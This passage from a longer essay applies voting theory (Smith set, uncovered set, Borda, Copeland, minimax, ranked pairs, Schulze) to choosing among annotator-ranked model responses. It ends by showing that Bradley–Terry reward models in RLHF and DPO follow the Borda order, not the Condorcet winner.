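Finding out whether there is a Condorcet winner takes far fewer votes than comparing every pair. We can hold a knockout, in which the loser of each contest is eliminated. With n responses, this takes n − 1 contests, because each contest eliminates one response. Only the survivor can be the Condorcet winner, because every other response has lost a contest. In a balanced knockout of 64 responses, the survivor has beaten only six others, so we still need to compare it with the remaining 57. If it beats all of them, it is the Condorcet winner; otherwise, there is none. This takes at most 63 + 57 = 120 majority votes.

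Without the final check, the order of the contests can decide the result. With these nine voters, the option that enters last always wins. If they first compare A with B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, the final winner is A, and if they start with A and C, the final winner is B.

The winner of a knockout always belongs to the Smith set, because a member can lose only to another member. If the options enter one at a time, whoever sets the order can make any member win. They put the options outside the set first, then the members in reverse order around the cycle that connects them, with the chosen member last. This works because each member beats the one that entered just before it.

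### A member that everyone would reject

The Smith set can contain an option that every voter likes less than another available option. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D, A |
| 2 | C, D, A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C, D |

A beats B, B beats C and D beats A, all by 2 to 1, and C beats D by 3 to 0. These results form a cycle through all four options, so all four are in the Smith set, including D, even though all three voters prefer C to D.

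An agenda can make D win. Under the amendment procedure, the group votes on two options, and the winner faces the next option on the agenda. If the order is C, B, A, D, then B beats C, A beats B, and D beats A. A majority prefers the winner in every vote, but the group ends up with D after eliminating C in the first vote.

This agenda leads to D only if people vote for whichever of the two options they prefer at each stage. In the second vote, forward-looking voters would realise that if they chose A, D would win in the end, but if they chose B, B would win. Voters 1 and 3 prefer B to D, so they would vote for B. Brandt and colleagues explain that forward-looking voting under this procedure always leads to an option in the Banks set, which contains only Pareto-optimal options.

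Foresight does not help under the successive procedure, in which the group accepts or rejects one option at a time. Suppose the order is D, A, B, C. If the group rejected D and A, it would choose B over C. A majority prefers A to B, so the group would accept A after rejecting D. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between D and A, and D wins by 2 to 1. Parliaments in the civil-law tradition often use the successive procedure, while the amendment procedure is more common in the Anglo-American tradition.

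### The uncovered set

The uncovered set excludes options like D. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. In the example, D beats only A, while C beats A and D, so C covers D. Nothing covers A, B or C, so these three form the uncovered set.

This matches the earlier description of the set using chains of at most two victories. If x loses to y and y does not cover x, then x beats something that beats y. In the example, D beats A, and A beats B, but the shortest chain from D to C has three steps. The Smith set allows chains of any length, so it includes D.

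The definition also explains why the uncovered set never includes a Pareto-dominated option. Suppose every voter prefers x to y. Then x beats y. If y beats a third option z, everyone who prefers y to z also prefers x to z, so x beats z as well. Therefore x covers y. An option can also be covered without being Pareto-dominated. Among the 21 voters in the first example, option A was Pareto-optimal, but C covered it because a Condorcet winner covers every other option.

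Brandt and colleagues also report the stronger result that any rule that uses only the list of which option beats which, and always selects Pareto-optimal options, must select from the uncovered set. When x covers y, there is always some profile with the same majority results in which everyone prefers x to y. The rule makes the same selection in every profile with those results, so if it selected y, it would select an option that is not Pareto-optimal in that profile.

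The uncovered set is also easy to compute. We write the results as a matrix, with a one for each victory and a zero elsewhere, and multiply it by itself. The product gives the number of two-step chains between each pair of options. For n options, the running time grows roughly as n^2.37, compared with n² for the Smith set (Suksompong, 2024, *Tournaments in COMSOC*).

Ties make the definition of covering less clear. The original 1980 version assumed an odd number of voters with strict preferences, and later authors extended it in several ways (Miller 2006, *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*).

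The uncovered set narrows the choice more in some problems than in others. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) studies groups choosing how to assign objects to people, with each possible assignment as an option. In its simulations, many profiles had an uncovered set of only two assignments.

### Stricter selections

Several other rules narrow the choice further. They give different answers in the example with three voters.

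| Rule | What it selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smith set | Options with a chain of victories to every other option | A, B, C, D |
| Uncovered set | Options with such chains of at most two steps | A, B, C |
| Copeland | Options with the most victories | B, C |
| Slater | The top option in a ranking that reverses the fewest majority results | B |

Slater's rule picks B because the ranking B, C, D, A reverses only one majority result, A's win over B. Finding the ranking that reverses the fewest results is hard when there are many options.

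Copeland's rule has a different problem when a list contains several versions of the same response. C and D both beat A and lose to B. Without D, A, B and C have one victory each, so Copeland's rule selects all three. B and C both beat D, so adding D gives them a second victory each and removes A from the selection, even though no one prefers D to C. The uncovered set is A, B and C with or without D.

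None of these rules can choose a single option when the only three options form a cycle. Each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so a rule that uses only the pairwise results and treats the options equally must select all three.

### Strategic voting and the larger set

Brandt and Lederer argue that, despite its weakness, the Smith set can be a better choice than the uncovered set because it resists strategic voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that always choose one option and under which any option can win. With three or more options, such a rule either gives one voter complete control or sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking. Brandt and Lederer avoid this result by letting the rule select a set of options, from which a tie-break later picks one.

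A false ranking counts as successful here only if it improves the final choice for the voter who submits it under at least one fixed tie-breaking order and does not make it worse under any other. For example, suppose two voters rank the options A, B, C, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. If the option with the most first places wins, A and C tie. The fifth voter can make C win by falsely ranking it first. This improves the result for that voter if the tie-break would have chosen A and changes nothing if it would have chosen C.

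When all voters rank honestly, the Smith set contains all three options, because they form a cycle. If the fifth voter instead submits the ranking C, B, A, the set contains only C. This change helps the voter if the tie-break would have chosen A but hurts the voter if it would have chosen B, so it does not count as successful.

Brandt and Lederer prove that, among rules that depend only on margins, the Smith set is the only one that meets three conditions. It resists false rankings in this sense, it gives the same result when the whole electorate is copied, and it selects each possible set of options for at least one profile. The last condition excludes cruder rules, such as the one that selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and every option otherwise.

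The protection depends on voters not knowing how the tie-break works. If the fifth voter knew the tie-break would choose A, the false ranking would benefit that voter. The theorem therefore supports selecting a set more strongly than it supports any procedure that uses a known rule to pick one response from the set.

A rule that uses only which option beats which cannot both resist false rankings in this sense and always meet the Pareto standard by avoiding options like D. Brandt and Lederer consider the Smith set's weakness tolerable because unanimous preferences are rare in large electorates and most real elections have a Condorcet winner. This defence is weaker for small panels of annotators, since three people with random rankings all agree on a quarter of pairs and usually have no Condorcet winner on long lists.

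If we have a small panel's full rankings, though, we can easily fix this by first removing every option that is not Pareto-optimal and then finding the Smith set of the rest. In the example, this removes D and leaves A, B and C. Brandt and Lederer note that this rule still resists false rankings, but that it loses this property if we reverse the two steps.

### Breaking the cycle

A rule can choose one option from a cycle by using the size of each victory. Among the original nine voters, B beats C by 7 to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Three well-known rules choose A, in effect by discarding C's victory over A, which is the narrowest.

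*Minimax* chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Here that is A, which loses only to C, and only by one vote.

*Ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed, goes through the victories from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts B over C, then A over B, and rejects C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C.

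*Schulze's method*, which the Debian software project uses, compares chains of victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of six votes, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of five, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct victory has a strength of six votes and the chain from B to A through C has only five.

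Choosing A overrides five of the nine voters, whereas choosing B would override six and choosing C would override seven. If the nine are a sample from a larger population, the 5–4 result can also be discounted because a different sample could easily reverse it. But if they are the whole group, there is no sampling error, and five of them still prefer C to A.

The rules also make different assumptions, which matter when there are more options. Minimax considers only the size of an option's worst defeat, not how many defeats it has. As a result, it can choose an option that loses to everything else:

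| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | D, A, B, C |
| 1 | D, B, C, A |
| 3 | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, A, B, D |

D loses to each of the others by 6 to 5. A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 8 to 3, and C beats A by 7 to 4. Minimax chooses D because its defeats are all narrow, although the Smith set contains only A, B and C. Applying minimax only to the Smith set would prevent this. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method always choose from the Smith set, but they can disagree about which member to choose. Suppose 100 voters produce these results:

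| Victory | Votes |
|---|---|
| A over B | 56–44 |
| B over D | 55–45 |
| C over D | 54–46 |
| D over A | 53–47 |
| B over C | 52–48 |
| C over A | 51–49 |

Ranked pairs accepts the first three victories. It then rejects D over A, because it has already placed A above B and B above D. It accepts B over C and rejects C over A, so A wins. Schulze's method keeps D's victory over A, which completes a chain from C to A with a strength of 53. The strongest chain from A to C has a strength of only 52, so C ranks above A. C also ranks above B and D, so C wins.

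Ranked pairs and Schulze's method each rely on an assumption that does not follow from majority rule. Ranked pairs assumes that a smaller majority should be disregarded when it conflicts with larger ones. Schulze's method assumes that support carries over from one contest to the next, even though each majority may consist of different people. Among the nine voters, Schulze's method gives A's chain to C a strength of six, but only four voters prefer A to C.

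It is also unclear what makes a victory weak when annotators can be indifferent. Among nine annotators, a 5 to 4 victory has more winning votes than a 4 to 0 victory with five annotators indifferent, but a smaller margin. A rule that measures strength by winning votes may therefore choose a different response from one that uses margins.

If a developer collects only three or five rankings per prompt, dropping the weakest victory can never settle a three-way cycle without a further tie-break. Each strict ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority results in such a cycle. With five annotators, the winning sides have at most ten votes in total and each needs at least three, so at least two of the results must be 3 to 2 and tie for weakest. With three annotators, all three results are 2 to 1. A single weakest victory is possible only with seven or more annotators, for example when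 the results are 5 to 2, 5 to 2 and 4 to 3.

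## Should the Condorcet winner be chosen when there is one?

Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Copeland's rule can choose different options when there is a cycle, but they all choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Social choice theorists call such rules Condorcet-consistent. Borda's rule is not Condorcet-consistent. It gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. In the first example, with 21 voters, C beat every other option, but Borda's rule would have chosen B.

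### The case for the winner

Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and the group picks y instead. The voters who prefer x to y outnumber those who prefer y to x, and they all agree on x as a replacement. If the group picks x, most voters may still have wanted something else, as 15 of the 21 did when C won, but no single alternative beats x in a head-to-head vote.

A Condorcet winner also remains the winner when options that it beats are added, because its other contests don't change. Many familiar rules lack this property. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries. In it, 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Kasich beats Trump by 60% to 40% and Rubio by 75% to 25%. But Trump wins under a rule that elects the candidate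 with the most first places, because Rubio takes first places from Kasich.

Voters also cannot easily displace a Condorcet winner by lying. Those who prefer another option y to the Condorcet winner x already rank y above x, so lying cannot gain y any votes against x. They can only try to make x lose to a third option and hope that the rule breaks the resulting cycle in their favour. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that majority rule is the only voting rule that resists false rankings, always gives a definite result, respects unanimity, treats voters and options equally, and compares any two options using only voters' rankings of those two. An extension of majority rule has all these properties wherever preferences cannot form a cycle.

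### Five voters and two answers

Liu and colleagues give a small example in which the two rules part ways.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | y1, y2, y3 |
| 3 | y3, y1, y2 |

Response y3 beats each of the others by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. Borda's rule picks y1, which gets 7 points to 6 for y3 and 2 for y2.

Saari (1999) points out in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* that an option's Borda score is also the total number of votes it receives in all its head-to-head contests. Here y1 gets two votes against y3 and five against y2, while y3 gets three in each contest. Both rules therefore use the same contests, but under Borda's rule a large win in one can make up for a narrow defeat in another. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every contest, so its Borda score is always above average, and it can come second under Borda's rule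 but never last.

The example arguably supports choosing y1, because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas two of the five rank y3 last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's choice as the compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, but they also report the standard complaint that such a rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

On the other reading, three of the five voters have the same favourite, y3, and do not get it. They lose because the options include y2, which all five voters consider worse than y1. If we remove y2, Borda's rule also picks y3, by 3 points to 2.

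### What the option in between reveals

The two voters who favour y1 rank y2 between y1 and y3, while the three who favour y3 rank y3 directly above y1. Maskin takes this as a sign that the two care more about the choice between y1 and y3 than the three do.

In this argument, an onlooker cannot tell the options apart, so any assignment of the same three values to them is equally likely. Suppose a voter's values are r, t and s, from highest to lowest. If the voter ranks a third option between x and y, the gap in value between x and y is r − s. Otherwise it is r − t or t − s. The gap is therefore wider on average when there is an option in between. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the best, middle and worst options are worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average. The expected total for the five voters is then 3.0 for y1 and 2.75 for y3.

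Arrow's independence condition rules out this kind of inference, since it requires the group to judge each pair only by how voters rank that pair. Maskin proposes a weaker condition, under which the result may also depend on how many options each voter places between the two. He proves that Borda's rule is the only one that meets this condition along with several mild ones, such as treating all voters alike, treating all options alike, and handling any profile. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups.

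This supports Borda's rule only to the extent that one accepts that way of weakening Arrow's condition. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken it differently, add five axioms that most known procedures satisfy, and arrive at Split Cycle, a method that discards the weakest victory in each cycle and chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

### Near-copies

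Unlike Maskin's onlooker, a developer can tell the options apart, and sometimes one response is a paraphrase of another. Suppose three annotators prefer x to y and two prefer y to x. Someone adds a slightly clumsier copy of y, which everyone ranks just below y. The first three annotators now rank x first, y second and the copy third, while the other two rank y first, the copy second and x third. Response x is still the Condorcet winner, beating both versions of y by 3 to 2, but Borda's rule now chooses y, with 7 points to x's 6.

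These are the rankings of the previous example with different labels. The place of y2 between y1 and y3 is some evidence of how far apart the two voters think those responses are if y2 is a real alternative, but almost no evidence if y2 is a paraphrase of y1. We cannot tell from the rankings alone which is true.

Enough copies can overturn almost any majority. If 90 people out of 100 prefer x to y, nine copies ranked just below y will put y ahead. Each of the 90 gives x one point more than y, but each of the other ten gives y ten points more than x.

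This problem is more serious for language models than for elections. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways, and reward learning ranks responses much as Borda's rule does.

Some defenders of Borda's rule don't regard its sensitivity to new options as a fault. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who saw the rule as a rough measure of how strongly people prefer one option to another. On this view, a longer list makes the measure less rough, so the result should be able to change. This is a good reply when the new options are varied, but adding copies of existing options makes the measure worse.

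Another remedy is to give responses in crowded regions less weight. Halpern and colleagues describe such a method, but its guarantee requires that preferences change only slightly between similar responses, so that people are almost evenly divided between a response and its near-copy. The example doesn't meet this condition, because all five annotators prefer y to the copy. Even if y and its copy share the weight of one response, y has a 57.5% chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn response, compared with 55% for x, counting a draw of the response itself as half a win.

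### Strong feelings and permanent minorities

Suppose 51 people slightly prefer x to y and 49 strongly prefer y to x. Then x is the Condorcet winner, although choosing y might do far more good. Borda's rule also chooses x, because with only two options it is the same as majority rule. The objection applies to any rule that uses only rankings.

Maskin objects to the obvious remedy of asking people how much they care, because we can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering the choice but have no comparable test of how strong the preference is. People would also have a reason to exaggerate, even with just two options.

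The votes may already contain some information about strength of preference if people who barely care choose almost at random, as many models of annotation assume. About half of the 51 would then pick y, which would win with roughly three quarters of the votes. This adjustment is limited, however, because someone who already chooses y every time would not add to its total by caring ten times as much. Halpern and colleagues also note that, with one comparison per annotator, an indifferent population can look exactly like one evenly split between strong opposing views.

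Another objection is that the same people can lose every time. If the same 60% of annotators agree on every prompt, the Condorcet winner will always be their favourite, and the other 40% will never get theirs. Liu and colleagues worry about this most for prompts that ask for opinions. It is less of a problem when the majority changes from prompt to prompt, since someone who is outvoted about length may be in the majority about caution.

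Borda's rule does not reliably protect a permanent minority either. If 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank C, B, A, the rule gives A 120 points, B 100 and C 80, so even B, the compromise, loses. A minority in this position needs limits on which responses may be on the list, or some way of sharing influence across prompts.

### Voters who ought to cancel out

Saari defends Borda's rule by considering which votes should cancel out, without appealing to strength of feeling. Two voters with opposite rankings cancel out under both Borda's rule and pairwise majority voting. Saari argues that three voters who rank y1, y2, y3; y2, y3, y1; and y3, y1, y2 should cancel out too, since each option comes first once, second once and last once. Borda's rule gives a tie for these three voters, but pairwise votes produce a cycle of 2–1 victories. When there are other voters, the margins from that cycle can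 decide which option is the Condorcet winner.

To apply this to the five voters, we add four more, two who rank y1, y3, y2 and two who rank the reverse, y2, y3, y1. The opposite rankings cancel, so no margin changes. Response y3 still beats each of the others by one vote, now 5 to 4, but the nine voters include two complete cyclic groups.

| Ranking | Nine voters | In the two cyclic groups | Left over |
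|---|---|---|---|
| y1, y2, y3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| y2, y3, y1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| y3, y1, y2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y1, y3, y2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Among the three remaining voters, y1 beats y3 by 2 to 1 and y2 by 3 to 0, so on Saari's view y1 should have won the original vote.

Saari concludes that the Condorcet winner "must be held suspect" because pairwise votes lose information. A cyclic group produces the same tallies as three irrational people, two of whom prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y1, while the third has all three preferences reversed. Counting each pair separately therefore loses the information that the real voters have transitive rankings.

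Risse replies that a cyclic group is balanced in positions but not in pairwise preferences. Each option occupies each position equally often, but two of the three voters prefer y1 to y2. Removing the group therefore takes two votes from y1 and only one from y2 in that contest. Someone who thinks that pairwise preferences are what count has no reason to accept that the group cancels. Risse believes that neither side can refute the other and that both rules are reasonable.

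This seems right, because the premise that cyclic groups cancel is already very close to Borda's rule. The premise also fits the original five voters poorly. None of them ranks y2 first, so they contain no cyclic group unless we add imaginary voters.

### Merging groups

The nine voters also illustrate an objection that does not depend on Saari's premise. Suppose the six voters in the cyclic groups and the three left over vote separately. The six are balanced, so a rule that treats voters and options equally must declare a three-way tie. The three choose y1. The Condorcet winner of the combined group is y3, even though one would expect the two groups to choose y1 together, since it is the only option that both select separately.

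Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick identified this conflict in 1978. Young had already shown that, among rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, only those that award points to options by their position in each voter's ranking always avoid it.

The conflict cannot arise when both groups have the same Condorcet winner, because that option's margins add up and it also wins the combined vote. Maskin lists several Condorcet-consistent rules, including Copeland's, that keep the top option when all the groups produce the same strict ranking. Failures also appear to be rare. For three options and very many voters, with all divisions of voters among the rankings equally likely, *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) reports that minimax fails in 0.37% of the pairs of profiles that have the same winner.

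### When it pays to stay at home

A voter would expect that submitting an honest ranking would never leave them worse off than not voting. Borda's rule meets this expectation because a ballot always gives more points to the option its voter prefers. Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* that with four or more options, every Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single option sometimes makes a voter worse off for submitting an honest ranking.

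Minimax fails in this example:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, B, D |
| 2 | B, D, A, C |
| 2 | C, B, D, A |

Each option loses at least one contest. A's worst defeats are by 4 to 3, B and C each have a defeat by 5 to 2, and D loses to B by 7 to 0, so minimax chooses A. Suppose two more voters rank the options D, A, B, C. Their votes widen D's victory over A to 6 to 3 and narrow C's victory over B to 5 to 4. B now has the smallest worst defeat and wins. The two new voters prefer A to B, so they would have got a better result by not voting.

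This cannot happen if there is a Condorcet winner both before and after the newcomers vote. If A is the Condorcet winner before they arrive and they prefer A to B, their votes increase A's margin over B, so B cannot become the Condorcet winner. The paradox therefore arises from how a rule handles profiles without a Condorcet winner.

Moulin's proof used 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) lowered this number to 12 with the help of a computer, and also found a Condorcet-consistent rule that avoids the paradox for four options and up to 11 voters. A panel of five annotators could use this rule, although it exists only as a lookup table. With three options, minimax avoids the paradox for any number of voters.

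Brandt, Hofbauer and Strobel, in *Exploring the No-Show Paradox for Condorcet Extensions*, estimated how often the paradox occurs under six Condorcet-consistent rules. With four options, the probability was below 4% for every rule except Copeland's in all the models of preferences they tried. It rose considerably with more options. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) found the same increase for a related failure, in which an option loses because additional voters rank it first.

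Real elections should give lower figures. If a Condorcet winner wins every contest by at least two votes, no single voter can displace it by voting or abstaining. Almost all the elections that Barbaro and Kurella examined had a Condorcet winner, and in surveys of this size, contests between parties are seldom decided by fewer than two votes.

Other rules can fail in similar ways. Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, adding ballots that rank an option last can make that option win. *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections* (2024) reports that this happens two to six times as often as the rule's better-known paradoxes.

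Annotators are unlikely to abstain for strategic reasons. The practical risk for a developer is that recruiting more people with a certain view could move the chosen response further from it.

### Votes as evidence

Some of these arguments depend on whether votes are evidence about a correct answer or claims on the outcome from people who want different things. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard training methods treat annotators' disagreements as noise around a shared truth, which fits only the first case.

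Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting a majority's judgement. If there are two possible answers and each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the correct one, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in the group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. The guarantee also fails if everyone relies on the same mistaken source.

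Young extended Condorcet's reasoning to longer lists in 1988. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, independently of the other judgements. The likelihood of the votes under a given ranking is then proportional to (p/(1 − p))^k, where k is the number of individual pairwise judgements that agree with it. If p is above one half, the ranking with the most agreement is the most likely to be correct, and a Condorcet winner always comes first in it. For the five voters, that ranking is y3, y1, y2, which agrees with 11 of their 15 judgements.

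But the response at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. To find the response most likely to be best, we have to add up, for each response, the likelihoods of all the rankings that put it at the top.

| Response at the top | Agreement of its two rankings, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| y1 | 10 and 9 |
| y2 | 5 and 4 |
| y3 | 11 and 6 |

If p is below about 59%, y1 is more likely than y3 to be the best response. Above that, y3 is more likely, and at 80% it is about three times as likely. Risse reports that, in general, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best when voters are only slightly better than chance. The Condorcet winner is therefore more likely to be best here only if the annotators are reasonably good judges.

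If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and three annotators prefer a response that says Sydney while two prefer one that says Canberra, Sydney is the Condorcet winner. Sydney is wrong, as anyone can check in an atlas, and nobody has a claim to have their mistake adopted. The complaints about strong feelings and permanent minorities don't apply here, though confidence may be relevant as a sign of knowledge. The votes also don't need to count equally. Someone who is right 95% of the time should outweigh seven people who are each right 60% of the time. Adding a paraphrase of the Canberra response would make Canberra win under Borda's rule, but only by luck, because a paraphrase is not evidence about which city is the capital.

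### Votes as claims

Now suppose the prompt asks whether a country should lower its voting age to 16. Response y3 argues in favour, y2 argues against, and y1 sets out both sides. Three annotators rank y3 first, y1 second and y2 third. The other two rank y1 first, y2 second and y3 third. This question can't be settled by looking up a fact, and the jury theorem does not apply if the annotators disagree because they have different values.

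The arguments about majorities and compromise apply fully here. Three of the five would vote to replace the balanced response with the one in favour. But nobody ranks the balanced response last, and the response against is not a paraphrase of it, so its position is some evidence that the other two strongly object to y3. It is also reasonable to consider how strongly they object and whether they are outvoted on every such prompt.

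Neither choice is unreasonable, but the case for y3 depends only on the direct votes, while Borda's case for y1 also depends on which other responses were on the list. This makes the Condorcet winner the better default when a developer has only rankings of machine-generated responses, many of which may be near-copies. Direct evidence that the minority cares much more would be a good reason to depart from that default.

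Many prompts combine both kinds of question. Someone who asks about the risks of giving birth at home needs accurate figures, and annotators may also disagree about how bluntly to present them. If annotators choose between whole responses, a developer can't tell from a 3–2 vote whether they disagreed about the figures or the tone. The developer would have to ask about the two separately to know whether to check the facts or weigh the annotators' wishes.

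## Do current ways of aligning models select the Condorcet winner?

Standard training fits one reward model to a large pool of comparisons instead of holding a separate vote on each prompt. Whether the trained model produces the Condorcet winner therefore depends on how the reward model handles disagreement in those comparisons.

### From comparisons to behaviour

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Annotators may choose between two of its responses to a prompt or rank a longer list, which developers then break into pairs. OpenAI, for example, reported in 2022 that it gave annotators four to nine responses to rank, which yields six to 36 pairs per prompt.

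The next step is to fit the reward model, which gives each response y a number r(y). Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers y to z depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. This is the same as minimising a loss, to which each comparison adds

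log(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response's reward is two points higher than the other's, 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, and 2.13 if it is two points lower. Training on a comparison therefore raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's, and the effect is stronger when the current rewards contradict the comparison.

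In the last step, developers train the language model to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

The first term favours responses with high rewards. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The penalty matters because the reward model is only reliable for responses like those that annotators have seen. A large β makes the penalty small. If the new model can match this objective perfectly, it produces each response with a probability proportional to

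(starting probability of y) × e^(β r(y))

Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward 1 higher. The higher-reward response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 10. When β is large enough, the model gives the highest-reward response almost every time.

At moderate values of β, the starting model still affects which responses the trained model produces. If the starting model was 100 times less likely to write y than z, y needs a reward advantage of 4.6/β for the trained model to be equally likely to write either. The trained model may therefore rarely produce the Condorcet winner even if the reward model ranks it first. The rest of this section is mostly about whether the reward model does rank it first.

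### Why rewards follow Borda's rule

Take a single prompt, and suppose that every annotator compares every pair of responses and that each response can have any reward at all. Let P(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. If we raise r(y) slightly, the loss from the pair y and z changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. When the loss is at its minimum, these changes cancel out across all of y's rivals, so

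sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over rivals z of P(y, z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score divided by the number of annotators, and the left-hand side is the reward model's prediction of that quantity. The two sides can be equal even if the reward model is wrong about every individual contest, as long as its errors for each response add up to zero.

We add one half, which is σ(r(y) − r(y)), to both sides so that the sum on the left includes y itself. The left-hand side is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. The function f is the same for every response and strictly increasing in t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

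Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it decades before reward models existed. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it applies to RLHF.

In the earlier example with five voters, y3 was the Condorcet winner and y1 had the highest Borda score. The Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit those votes are 0.31 for y1, 0 for y3 and −1.24 for y2.

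| Contest | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| y1 over y3 | 40% | 58% |
| y1 over y2 | 100% | 82% |
| y3 over y2 | 60% | 78% |

The predictions for y1 add up to 140%, as the real shares do, but the reward model wrongly predicts that y1 beats y3. It underestimates how often y1 beats y2 and makes up for this by overestimating how often y1 beats y3. If the starting model gives y1 and y3 equally often and β is 10, the trained model gives y1 about 21 times as often as y3, the response that most annotators prefer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which presents the same votes as a choice of favourite colour, calls the outcome counterintuitive.

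The theorem describes an ideal case. In practice, annotators compare only some pairs, so a response's score depends on which others it is compared with. This is also why near-copies can change the result. If annotators agree closely, or if their votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the Borda order and the majority order are the same, and the Condorcet winner gets the highest reward. The two orders differ only when people disagree in a way that a single scale cannot describe.

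Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, has the same problem. It fits the language model's own probabilities to the comparisons instead of training a separate reward model, but it minimises the same loss. It uses the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed a response's probability in place of the reward.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

A small change to the data makes the reward model Condorcet-consistent. The developer trains it only on which response the majority preferred in each pair, rather than on every vote. P(y, z) is then 1 if y beats z and 0 if it loses, so the right-hand side of the equation becomes the number of rivals that y beats, which is its Copeland score. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so the rewards follow the Copeland order, which always puts a Condorcet winner first.

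The loss then has no minimum, because a Condorcet winner never loses a pair and raising its reward always lowers the loss a little more. A small penalty on the squared size of the rewards gives the loss a minimum. The penalty adds another term that rises with r(y) to the left-hand side, so the order stays the same.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, call this method Copeland RLHF. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects already reduce their annotators' votes to majority labels, though they do so to remove noise. The drawback is that a 3–2 vote counts for as much as a 5–0 vote.

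Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary RLHF is often Condorcet-consistent. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses, since a second annotator would double the cost. Every P(y, z) is then 0 or 1, and the reward model ranks the responses in the Copeland order of the labels. If one response wins all of its comparisons, it gets the highest reward.

The theorem is correct, but the "majority" in each contest is a single annotator. Suppose 60% of people prefer x to each of three rivals, and different annotators judge each pair. With one annotator per pair, x wins all three comparisons only 22% of the time. If five annotators judge each pair and the majority decides the label, x wins all three 32% of the time, and with 101 annotators per pair, about 94%. If a single annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the Condorcet winner that the reward model finds is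 that annotator's favourite.

The assumption also treats each prompt in isolation. A real reward model learns from many prompts at once, and it cannot give very different rewards to the same response when two prompts are nearly identical. If one annotator judges the first prompt and someone with opposite views judges the second, the reward model has to average their labels, so it behaves like Borda's rule again. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their result explains why RLHF works well in practice. It seems more likely that RLHF works well where annotators mostly agree, since almost any rule would work there.

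### What a reward function can represent

A reward function ranks responses in a single order regardless of the training method, and majority preferences may not fit any such order. Liu and colleagues prove that some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

One direction is easy to prove. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rewards would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Longer cycles lead to the same contradiction.

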